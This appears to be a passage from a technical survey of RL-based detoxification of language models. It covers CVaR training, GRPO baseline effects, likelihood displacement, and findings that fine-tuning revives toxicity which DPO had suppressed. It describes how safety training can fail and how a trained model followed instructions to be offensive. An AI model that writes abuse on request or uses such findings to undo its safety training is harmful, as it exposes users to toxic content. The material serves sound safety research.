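Risk-averse PPO was slightly less fluent than ordinary PPO, with about 5% higher perplexity on a fixed set of non-toxic text. In a third task, completing film reviews in a positive tone, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

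Chaudhary and colleagues also trained GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, but only on film reviews. The reward on the riskiest prompts was −1.51 with ordinary PPO and −1.11 with the risk-averse version. This suggests the method works on a larger model, but it is not evidence about toxicity.

CVaR training does little for a prompt whose outputs go from harmless to mildly toxic. If their toxicity score rises from 0.05 to 0.30, they may never be among the worst fifth, so the algorithm discards them and gets no signal that they have become worse. The method is therefore better suited to prompts whose outputs stay toxic than to those whose outputs became more toxic during training.

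### Choosing the level of caution after training

Chaudhary and colleagues' method needs a separate training run for each α. In September 2026, Liu, Wu and colleagues introduced a policy that takes α as an input along with the prompt (*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*). The same model could then be used with a low α for a medical service and a higher one for a creative writing tool.

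In each round, the algorithm samples prompts, pairs each with a value of α, and generates several outputs for each pair. It then calculates G, the reward minus the KL penalty, for every output. Instead of sorting the outputs and discarding the best, it uses an equivalent definition of CVaR:

CVaR_α(G) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[ max(η − G, 0) ] }

The best value of η is the cut-off for the worst fraction. In the earlier example with ten outputs, η is 1. Only the output with a reward of −4 is below η. It falls short by 5, so the average shortfall over all ten outputs is 0.5. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2.5, and 1 − 2.5 is −1.5, as before. A small network learns to predict η for each combination of prompt and α while the policy trains.

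The policy has five small sets of additional weights, and a small network determines how to combine them for a given α. Together they add about 1% to the size of Pythia-70M, the 70-million-parameter model used in the main experiments.

The researchers trained this policy at α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at values in between. They also used Chaudhary and colleagues' method to train policies at single values of α. The table gives average toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts, where lower is better.

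| Model | Worst 20% of outputs | Worst 80% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.460 | 0.400 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.086 |
| Adjustable policy, with α set to 0.2 or 0.8 to match | 0.105 | 0.083 |

The policies trained at 0.9 and 0.1 have almost the same average toxicity over the worst 80% of outputs, a measure close to an ordinary average. On the worst 20%, the policy trained at 0.9 is nearly three times as toxic as the one trained at 0.1. Both are much less toxic than the original model, so this is another case of outputs staying toxic rather than becoming more toxic.

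The adjustable policy did about as well as policies trained separately for each level of risk. Simply describing the desired level of caution in the prompt worked poorly, scoring 0.390 on the worst 20%. The same classifier supplied the reward and scored these outputs, but a separate judge, Google's Gemma 4, also rated the adjustable policy about as highly as the separately trained ones.

Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR for each prompt and then average over prompts, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues select the worst outputs from a batch of different prompts. Calculating CVaR for each prompt protects against rare toxic outputs that a prompt's own average would hide. But averaging over prompts can still hide worse results on a few of them.

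There is also no accepted rule for choosing α. A user who can set it may choose a high value to make the model less cautious, so the researchers recommend that developers restrict the range in high-stakes uses.

### Noisy estimates and wasted outputs

Estimates of the worst cases are noisy because they use little of the data. At an α of 0.05, they use only seven outputs from a batch of 128. If rewards varied as much among those seven as in the whole batch, the standard error of their average would be more than four times as large as for the whole batch. A few unusual outputs could then determine the direction of an update.

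Zhao and colleagues point out that discarding the rest of the batch also wastes most of the computation. As training succeeds, the policy writes fewer toxic outputs, which leaves less to learn from. Their alternative, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce low-reward outputs that the policy might still write, then lowers the policy's probability of writing them. It also continues ordinary training to keep the average reward high.

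In tests on a Llama model with one billion parameters, RePULSe produced fewer very bad outputs than the ordinary methods at the same average reward after the KL penalty, even though its policy received only half as many updates. The tests used a general reward model and a mix of ordinary and adversarial prompts. Measuring CVaR instead led to a similar conclusion. However, RePULSe's second model learns to write harmful text, so a capable version would itself be dangerous if it leaked.

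### How a focus on the worst cases magnifies classifier errors

Focusing on the worst outputs is harder to justify when the classifier can be wrong. CVaR is equivalent to a weighted average that gives the worst cases up to 1/α times their ordinary weight, so at an α of 0.05, a classifier error among those cases can count 20 times as much as in an ordinary average.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, calculated how much such errors could matter in a simplified setting. Their algorithm learns a reward from K human comparisons, and an adversary has reversed up to M of the answers. Apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the algorithm's total loss compared with the best policy grows no faster than

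(d/κ) · √(K/α) + d · M / (κ · α)

Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ reflects how strongly people's choices respond to differences in reward. The first term comes from learning from limited data, and the second comes from the reversed answers. Lowering α from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the first term by about 4.5 and the second by 20. The two terms give an upper limit for a simple mathematical model, so the actual effect on a language model could be much smaller.

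When a toxicity classifier wrongly flags harmless text, that text gets a low reward, so it falls among the worst cases and CVaR training concentrates on it. Toxic text that the classifier misses gets a high reward, so CVaR training ignores it. RePO has a similar weakness, because it treats a toxic response with a cost below zero as safe and trains the policy only for helpfulness.

This problem could grow as detoxification succeeds. Welbl and colleagues found that false positives and mentions of minority groups then make up more of the flagged outputs. A policy trained mainly on such outputs could learn to avoid mentioning those groups while receiving no penalty for veiled insults.

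*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) deals with biased classifiers by filtering a model's outputs instead of retraining the model. The filter blocks responses whose machine score exceeds an adjustable cut-off, and its performance depends on the highest human toxicity score among the responses it lets through. In the experiment, however, the standard Detoxify classifier replaced the human raters, and a version retrained on biased data supplied the machine scores, so the results don't show how well the method would work with human judgements.

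## How a single training step can make toxic text more likely

On a single prompt, the best policy for the objective favours neutral text over toxic text, provided the classifier scores both correctly. But one training step does not always move the model towards that policy, because the algorithm learns from only a few sampled outputs and evaluates each one relative to the others.

### Rewarding the least toxic of several toxic outputs

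PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which reinforce any output whose reward is above a baseline. GRPO's baseline is the average reward of a group of outputs for one prompt. If the whole group is toxic, the baseline is low, so the least toxic outputs score above it and become more likely even though they are toxic.

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, and the policy samples four times. It draws the severely toxic output once and the mildly toxic one three times. The average reward is −1.5, so the severe output has an advantage of −1.5 and each mild one has an advantage of 0.5.

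| Output | Reward | Probability before | Summed advantage | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely toxic | −3 | 30% | −1.5 | 2.3% |
| Mildly toxic | −1 | 60% | 1.5 | 94.2% |
| Neutral | 3 | 10% | 0 | 3.5% |

Each output has a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that logit. With a step size of 1, the update adds each output's summed advantage to its logit. Before normalization, this multiplies the severe output's probability by exp(−1.5), or 0.22, and the mild output's by exp(1.5), or 4.48. The three values become 0.067, 2.689 and 0.1, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the last column.

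The expected reward rises from −1.20 to −0.91, but the toxic share also rises, from 90% to 96.5%. Some designers might still accept this result because severe toxicity almost disappears. However, the neutral output loses two-thirds of its probability even though it received no penalty.

A step size of 1 is unrealistically large, and PPO's limit on each update would stop the change much earlier. A smaller step would still lower the neutral output's probability, but by less. The KL penalty would not help on the first update, because the policy and the reference model are still identical, so every output's penalty is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that GRPO usually also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here that would make the step 15% larger without changing its direction.

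At the next step, the chance that a group of four samples includes a neutral output is 13%, down from 34%. In 79% of groups, all four outputs would be mildly toxic and receive the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a real GRPO run. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to judge which of two answers to a coding or maths problem was correct, and gave wrong verdicts a reward of −1 or −2. In one group the average reward was −1.125, so a wrong verdict that earned −1 had an advantage of 0.125. In one early training batch, 18% of outputs were wrong verdicts with positive advantages. Toxicity rewards also distinguish bad outputs from worse ones, so the same thing could happen in detoxification.

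### How the baseline changes the result

Garg and colleagues' remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below a fixed threshold. Working out its effect requires the general form of the update. A sampled output y with advantage A changes the logits as follows:

- the logit of y changes by A · (1 − π(y))
- the logit of every other output z changes by −A · π(z)

Advantages measured from the group average add up to zero, so the terms containing π cancel across the group and the first example needed only addition. These terms don't cancel with other baselines. The next table applies the update to the same four samples with three baselines. One of them, the baseline from Faal and colleagues' detoxification run, equals the mildly toxic output's reward in this example.

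| Baseline | Severely toxic | Mildly toxic | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Group average (−1.5) | 2.3% | 94.2% | 3.5% |
| Reward of the most probable output (−1) | 3.4% | 91.0% | 5.6% |
| Fixed threshold (0) | 6.6% | 80.0% | 13.3% |

Only the threshold raises the probability of the neutral output. This agrees with *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), which found in much simpler problems that a low baseline makes a policy repeat whatever it has just sampled, and that a higher baseline weakens this tendency.

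The threshold had mixed results in Garg and colleagues' experiments. After training on coding problems, average accuracy on new coding problems was 65.5% with the threshold and 67.1% with ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on maths problems was 61.7% with the threshold and 60.2% without it. In a detoxification run, a natural threshold would be the reward at which the classifier assigns equal probability to a text being toxic or harmless, but none of these experiments tested that.

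### When the policy samples no neutral text

The neutral output lost probability in the first example because the policy happened not to sample it. The average update over all possible groups of four changes each output's logit by

3 · π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

Here r̄ is the policy's expected reward, −1.2. (The factor is 3 instead of 4 because each output's own reward is part of its baseline.) The logits of the severe, mild and neutral outputs change by −1.62, 0.36 and 1.26, which would raise the neutral output's probability from 10% to 28% and lower the toxic share to 72%.

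Individual groups can differ greatly from this average. About 52% of groups contain both mild and severe outputs but no neutral one, and all of these make the neutral output less probable. Another 14% contain four identical toxic outputs and change nothing. The remaining 34% include a neutral output and usually raise its probability a lot. For example, a group with one severe, two mild and one neutral output would raise it from 10% to 93%.

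If neutral text is rare enough, even the average update lowers its probability at first. Suppose the neutral output starts at 0.1%, the severe one at 33.3% and the mild one at 66.6%. The formula multiplies each output's advantage by its probability, so the neutral logit rises by only 0.014 while the mild one rises by 1.32. After rescaling, the neutral output's probability falls to 0.04%. With small steps, it starts to recover only once the severe output is less than about four times as common as the neutral one. By then the severe output is so rare that the mild output's advantage is very small.

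*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this a "gravity well", in which training moves towards a mediocre action and then slows down. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, with exact updates, the best action's probability keeps rising once its logit gets the largest increase. The neutral output meets that condition when it starts at 10% but not at 0.1%.

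These examples are more extreme than most detoxification runs. Hugging Face measured average toxicity scores of 0.16 to 0.19 for three models before detoxification, even on toxic prompts, so most of their outputs probably scored as neutral. The danger is greatest on unusual prompts that almost always lead the policy to write something toxic.

### The squeezing effect

Lowering one output's probability must raise the probability of others, and the trainer does not choose which. Suppose the algorithm penalises only the severe output in the example, with an advantage of −3. By the general update rule, the mild output's logit rises by 1.8 and the neutral one's by 0.3, because each rises in proportion to its own probability. After rescaling, the mild output's probability is 95.5% and the neutral one's is 3.6%. The toxic share has risen from 90% to 96.4%, even though the algorithm penalised only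 toxic text.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They proved for a simple classifier that penalising one option always lowers its probability and raises that of the most probable remaining option. Options with low probability generally become even less likely, even if they are good. The effect is stronger if the probabilities are concentrated on a few options, or if the penalised option was already unlikely.

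They experimented with DPO, which usually trains on fixed pairs of outputs that people or other models wrote. The policy would therefore rarely write many of the rejected outputs itself, which makes squeezing worse. During training, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected outputs fell, along with those of all the similar outputs that the researchers tracked. The lost probability went to whatever the model was already most likely to write, which may explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after DPO.

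In reinforcement learning, the policy samples its own outputs, so it seldom has to learn from very unlikely ones, which should make squeezing weaker. Squeezing makes toxic text more common if the most probable remaining output is a milder insult, as in the example, but helps detoxification if that output is a bland sentence.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO increases the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs. If these log-probabilities go from −2 and −3 to −4 and −8, the gap grows from 1 to 4, but the preferred output becomes less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall likelihood displacement. The lost probability can go to outputs that are just as good, which is harmless, but it can also go to outputs with the opposite meaning.

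The first test used one-word answers to a single prompt. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the average probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the training method, raises the probability of words whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of their shared negative meaning, and the remaining direction can favour "Yes".

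The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of responses to unsafe prompts, then trained each model with DPO to prefer refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models were already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. For those prompts, DPO penalised one refusal in favour of another, and probability moved from refusals to harmful answers.

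The researchers traced the failure to pairs of responses that the model represents similarly, which they identified with a similarity score. Most high-scoring pairs contained either two refusals or two harmful answers. Training on either kind alone also reduced refusals. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead.

Detoxification with DPO could fail in the same way if many of its preference pairs contained two similar insults or two harmless replies. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, however, DPO more than halved the toxicity rate.

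### The same effect in group-based reinforcement learning

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found likelihood displacement in GRPO too, even though GRPO trains the policy on its own outputs. They sampled eight answers to each of a set of maths questions. For each question with both right and wrong answers, they made one GRPO update from the original weights and measured how the log-probabilities of the right answers changed. These barely rose for some questions and fell for others.

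Penalising the wrong answers was mostly responsible for holding back the right ones. When the researchers ignored negative advantages, the likelihood of the right answers usually rose much more. GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so it penalises the correct steps in a wrong answer along with the mistake. In one example, a wrong answer listed the prime numbers below 30 correctly but then left one out of the final count. Penalising the whole answer also discouraged the steps it shared with the right answers.

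But removing all penalties lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model's average score on five benchmarks to 39.8%, from 41.1% with ordinary GRPO. Reducing the penalty only on tokens that closely resembled parts of right answers raised the average to 41.9%.

A toxic output can likewise consist mostly of harmless words. If a polite description of a neighbour ends in an insult, a single penalty for the whole output also discourages polite descriptions. Scoring each sentence separately would limit this, which may be one reason sentence-level rewards reduced toxicity further in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

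In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), the effect built up over many steps. The researchers trained models to answer questions with a search engine. Between about steps 60 and 120 of one run, the reward kept rising while the probability of correct responses slowly fell. The probability then dropped sharply and training collapsed. In tests of single updates from this last phase, correct responses became less likely on more than half of the questions. Many wrong responses had begun with a correct search, so penalties for a wrong final answer also discouraged good searches. The model eventually wrote random tokens. Adding a regulariser that penalised drops in the probability of good responses prevented the collapse.

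Neither study measured toxicity. They show that a group-based update can lower the probability of good outputs even when the policy has sampled them. In detoxification, however, the lost probability might shift to other harmless text.

### Spill-over between prompts

Because prompts share the model's weights, an update on one also changes the outputs for others. Ren and Sutherland describe the change in the log-probabilities for a second prompt, x₂, after one small update on a prompt x₁ and an output y₁:

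change for x₂ ≈ −η · A(x₂) · K(x₂, x₁) · G(x₁, y₁)

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the direction in which the training example pushes the logits. K measures how similarly the logits for the two prompts depend on the model's weights, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. If K is close to zero, training on x₁ hardly changes the model's predictions for x₂.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on a picture of a 4 also made it more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike, but had little effect on digits that look different. This kind of spill-over is often useful in detoxification, since learning to avoid an insult on one prompt should help on similar prompts. But when an update makes a mild insult more probable, that effect can also spread.

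Spill-over can cause harm even when every reward is correct. In the earlier example, "Yes, all of them" deserves a high reward after the question about library books but not after the one about immigrants. If the model represents the two questions similarly, rewarding that answer after the first also makes it more likely after the second. Razin and colleagues proved a related result for DPO: training on other prompts can make a preferred output less probable, even if those prompts have quite different preferred and rejected outputs.

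In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) found indirect evidence that reinforcement learning can make a policy worse on individual prompts. They trained a policy on mazes with exactly one correct solution each and measured how often it solved a maze at least once in several attempts. This rate could fall during training, which can happen only if the policy becomes less likely to solve some of the mazes. The result does not show which updates caused the losses, and toxicity would need a separate test.

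### Larger groups

Sampling more outputs per prompt makes it less likely that an update will miss the neutral ones. But a modest increase can make things worse. Plyusov and colleagues calculated how often a group of N outputs changes the policy without containing a particular rare, good output:

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

Here τ is the probability of the rare output, and μ is the combined probability of all outputs with the higher of two rewards. The formula also works for the first example if τ is 0.1 and μ is 0.7, the combined probability of the mild and neutral outputs.

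| Outputs per group | Groups that lower the neutral output's probability | Groups that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 19% |
| 4 | 52% | 34% |
| 8 | 41% | 57% |
| 16 | 19% | 81% |
| 32 | 3% | 97% |

Very small groups do less damage because their outputs are often identical, which leaves the policy unchanged. Plyusov and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 10,000 correct answers among 128,000 options. Medium-sized groups quickly raised the total probability of correct answers but concentrated it on a few of them.

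The best evidence for very large groups is in *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which continued training a reasoning model that had stopped improving, with either 16 or 512 outputs per prompt. The model's maths score rose from 61.69 to 62.02 after 134 hours with groups of 16, and to 62.85 after 123 hours with groups of 512. On a set of reasoning puzzles, its score peaked at 62.10 and then fell to 61.45 with the smaller groups, but reached 62.82 with the larger ones. The gains are small, and the two runs also used different learning rates and numbers of prompts per step.

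The closest evidence for detoxification is Hugging Face's observation that larger mini-batches made training smoother and improved test results. But a mini-batch can contain many different prompts, so this is not a test of group size.

Finding very rare outputs with larger groups also takes a lot of compute. If neutral text has a probability of 0.1%, the policy needs about 700 samples for an even chance of producing it at least once. Plyusov and colleagues' method takes less compute and shrinks updates from groups where most outputs already succeed. With groups of eight outputs per prompt, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 70.3% of maths problems at least once in 256 attempts, up from 64.1% without the method.

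### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

Training the policy to imitate neutral continuations first would make it more likely to sample them later. In the example, raising the neutral output's probability from 0.1% to 10% would reverse the direction of the average update. However, this kind of training can also lower the average reward, as it did when Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on non-toxic text.

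The evidence from DPO is also mixed. Ren and Sutherland found that ordinary fine-tuning for longer before DPO made the later fall in probabilities worse. They had more success when they first trained the model on both the preferred and rejected outputs, so that the rejected ones were less unlikely when DPO penalised them. In detoxification, this would mean teaching the model to write toxic text before training it to stop, which would be risky if the second stage failed.

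### Keeping neutral examples in the batch

A developer can add neutral outputs to the training batch when the policy fails to sample any. The update must raise the probability of these outputs, not just include their scores in the group average. The policy did not generate the added text, so the usual PPO calculation does not apply to it directly. A simple alternative is to add a supervised term that trains the policy to predict neutral text throughout training.

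Razin and colleagues tested a similar term in DPO, using the preferred responses. It prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering out similar pairs raised the refusal rate more. Training on a separate set of responses labelled by human raters also avoided the drop. These results support keeping clearly good and clearly bad examples together, but the evidence comes from refusal training on fixed pairs. These studies did not test whether doing so helps in reinforcement learning against a toxicity score.

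## Prompts and instructions unlike those used in training

Reinforcement learning changes a policy's outputs on its training prompts, but users send it other prompts. This difference, called distribution shift, can make the policy more toxic than its test results suggested, and on some prompts more toxic than the reference model.

### Why a gain on some prompts may not carry over

The reward and the KL penalty are computed only on responses to the training prompts. On other prompts, the objective neither rewards harmless text nor keeps the policy close to the reference model, so any change in the model's outputs is a side effect of updating weights that all prompts share.

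The average can also get worse because the new prompts are harder. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and on another 1,000 with high scores for severe toxicity. A classifier labeled 1.0% of the outputs toxic for the random prompts and 7.2% for the severe ones. The overall rate would be 1.6% if one prompt in ten were severe and 4.1% if half were, even though the model would behave the same way on each prompt.

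Longer outputs also have more chances to contain something toxic. Detoxification experiments often use half a sentence as the prompt and stop the output after 20 tokens, while a conversation with a chatbot can run to thousands of tokens. If each stretch of 20 tokens has an independent 1% chance of being toxic, a 400-token answer has an 18% chance of containing something toxic. A long prompt may also contain several insults, which give the policy more abuse to continue.

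Toxicity can rise on prompts about particular groups of people even when it falls overall, as the uneven gains in the run by Faal and colleagues suggested. Hawkins and colleagues included 100 prompts each about race, gender, age and religion. When Meta turned Llama-2-7B into a chat model, the share of toxic outputs over all 2,400 prompts fell from 9.2% to 6.3%, mostly because the rate on severe prompts halved. That overall figure hides a rise from 7% to 15% on the gender prompts. With only 100 prompts, the rise could be due to chance, and the identity terms themselves may have affected the classifier's scores.

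### InstructGPT and the instruction to be offensive

A user can also ask for toxic text. The best-known test of this used OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and first trained it to imitate answers that people had written. They then had people rank several answers to each prompt and trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they used PPO to train the policy against that reward model on about 31,000 customer prompts.

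The toxicity test used 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread roughly evenly from harmless to very toxic. Each model completed the prompts under three conditions: with no instruction, with an instruction to complete the sentence in a "polite, respectful, and unbiased manner", and with an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language". The table gives the average Perspective scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters.

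| Model | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| Supervised training only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| PPO | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 |
| PPO with pretraining text mixed in | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

The paper calls the model in the last row InstructGPT. During PPO, it was also trained to predict text of the kind GPT-3 was trained on, which helped it keep its other abilities.

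PPO barely changed the average toxicity score when there was no instruction. The PPO model was less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction, but its score was 50% higher than GPT-3's with the offensive one. An evaluator could therefore conclude that training had reduced toxicity, increased it or had no effect, depending on the instruction.

The supervised model scored only 0.256 when told to be offensive, so the rise came with the reinforcement learning step. The comparison is imperfect because PPO started from a different supervised model, which was trained on the human answers twice instead of 16 times, along with some pretraining text. But that model's training was somewhere between that of GPT-3 and that of the supervised model in the table, and neither of those scored above 0.285.

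The reward in this experiment was general human preference, not a toxicity score. Ouyang and colleagues told the people who ranked answers during training to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. Training therefore made the policy better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive, which explains the rise in toxicity without any failure of a toxicity classifier.

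Results for the smaller models mostly fit this explanation. When told to be offensive, the PPO model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.254 and GPT-3 of the same size scored 0.250, perhaps because a model that small couldn't follow the instruction well. With six billion parameters, the PPO model scored 0.382 and GPT-3 scored 0.261. But the effect did not simply grow with size, since the highest score, 0.512, came from the six-billion-parameter model trained with pretraining text mixed in.

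People also rated outputs for 1,729 of the prompts. They found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 when both were told to be respectful, and about equally toxic when neither had an instruction, which matches Perspective's scores. They did not rate the outputs for the offensive instruction, so only Perspective's scores support the largest change.

A reward based on a toxicity score would discourage a policy from following an instruction to write abuse only if similar instructions appeared in training. A policy trained only on half-finished sentences never receives such an instruction, so it is never penalized for following one. If it is later trained to follow instructions, it may follow requests for abuse too.

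Ouyang and colleagues let their models carry out harmful requests, but planned to explore training later models to refuse them. Refusals change what a toxicity test measures. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the researchers sent unsafe requests to several open models and to OpenAI's more recent GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini answered fewer of these requests than the open models did. The researchers scored toxicity only for the requests that a model answered. They warn that a model that refuses nearly everything can still be dangerous if its few answers are harmful, and an average over all requests would largely hide those answers.

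### What preference training leaves in the weights

How a policy behaves on unfamiliar prompts depends partly on whether training removed its ability to write toxic text or only made it use that ability less. Several studies have examined the model's internals to find out which happened, but most of them trained the model with DPO rather than reinforcement learning against a score.

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, x, and each layer adds something to that list. Part of each layer, called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), contains thousands of neurons. Every neuron has a key vector k, which determines how strongly it responds to x, and a value vector v, which it adds to the list:

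MLP output = Σ mᵢ · vᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. A neuron's value vector may make swear words more likely, but it has little effect unless x matches the neuron's key.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for neurons that promote toxic words in GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using only the model's internal numbers. The probe gives a direction that represents toxicity, and they chose the 128 value vectors closest to it. Some promoted swear words, and others words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting one of these vectors from the model's last layer lowered the average Perspective toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on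 1,199 prompts chosen to draw out extremely toxic text.

They then trained the model with DPO on about 24,000 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The score on the same prompts fell to 0.208, but the weights had barely changed, and the toxic value vectors were still there. Many tiny changes across the layers had together shifted x so that it matched the toxic neurons' keys less well. If k · x for one of these neurons falls from 2 to 0.2, the neuron adds only a small fraction of what it added before.

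To confirm this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above where it had started. They suspect that the pressure to stay close to the reference model, which DPO shares with PPO, leads training to work around toxic neurons instead of removing them.

### Neurons that shift towards toxicity

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, showed that quieter toxic neurons explain only a small part of the improvement. They studied four models and measured how each neuron's contribution changed along the toxicity direction w:

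Δᵢ = (mᵢ · vᵢ before DPO − mᵢ · vᵢ after DPO) · w

A positive Δ means that DPO moved the neuron away from toxicity. Depending on the model, 52% to 58% of neurons had a positive Δ, and the rest moved towards toxicity.

To find out which neurons mattered, the researchers set chosen neurons in the original model to their average activation after DPO. The scores below come from the Detoxify classifier, on the 1,199 prompts that Lee and colleagues used.

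| Model | Original | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Only neurons that moved away from toxicity changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. Much of the rest comes from small shifts in a huge number of other neurons. Some of these promote the opposite of toxic language, and DPO makes them more active.

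When Yang and colleagues changed only the neurons that had moved towards toxicity, all four models became more toxic than the originals. A training run that lowers toxicity can therefore include many changes that would raise it by themselves, because other changes outweigh them. In GPT-2 Medium and Mistral, leaving out the harmful changes gave a lower toxicity score than DPO itself. The balance between harmful and helpful changes is an average over one set of English prompts. It could be less favourable on prompts that activate the neurons differently, but the experiment did not test this.

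Describing toxicity as one direction is also a simplification. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium, some neurons became less toxic along one and more toxic along another. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) treats toxicity as a set of directions and removes all of them from the MLP weights. This lowered toxicity scores more than rival methods did.

In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) located toxicity in the early layers of TinyLlama but in the late layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They edited the weights in those layers to suppress it. When they edited the MLPs, the share of outputs flagged by a safety classifier fell about six percentage points in both models. When they edited only the attention parts, which move information between tokens, it rose 4.6 points in TinyLlama and 3.6 in Llama. The researchers suggest that the edits triggered refusals,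 which the classifier counted as toxic, so some of this rise may not be a real increase in toxicity.

Findings about DPO may not apply to PPO or GRPO. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with six methods and tested how easily probes could distinguish good answers from bad ones using the models' internal activations. PPO left this separation mostly unchanged, GRPO made it clearer, and DPO made it less clear in two of the three models. The study used general preference data, so it didn't test toxicity directly. But if PPO changes a model's internals so little, there is no particular reason to expect it to erase toxic features that DPO leaves in place.

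### How harmless fine-tuning brings toxicity back

Developers often fine-tune a released chat model for their own purposes. The training objective usually has no term for toxicity, so fine-tuning can undo the small changes that had kept toxic text rare.

Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 instructions and answers for tasks such as summarising and answering questions, with no intentionally toxic text. They made one pass through the data using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small number of added weights. The table gives the share of toxic outputs over their 2,400 prompts.

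| Model | Pretrained version | Chat version | Chat version after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxicity rose in every model except Llama-2. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B returned almost to the level of their pretrained versions, as one would expect if the developers' training had only covered up the toxicity. Gemma-2B ended well above its pretrained version, so something else must have contributed. Perhaps training on Dolly's direct answers made it comply with prompts it would once have deflected.

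Some of the larger increases were on prompts about groups of people. For Gemma-2-2B, the rate rose from 1% to 10% on both the race and religion prompts. The absolute figures in the table are less reliable than the differences because they come from Meta's Dynabench classifier, which missed most of the toxic news comments in Yue and Vance's comparison.

The purpose of fine-tuning does not reliably predict its effect. Hawkins and colleagues also tested models that hobbyists and companies had fine-tuned and shared online. A deliberately "uncensored" version of Llama-2 produced toxic text for 10% of the prompts, but a similar version of Gemma-2-2B did so for 0.8%, close to the original model's 0.6%.

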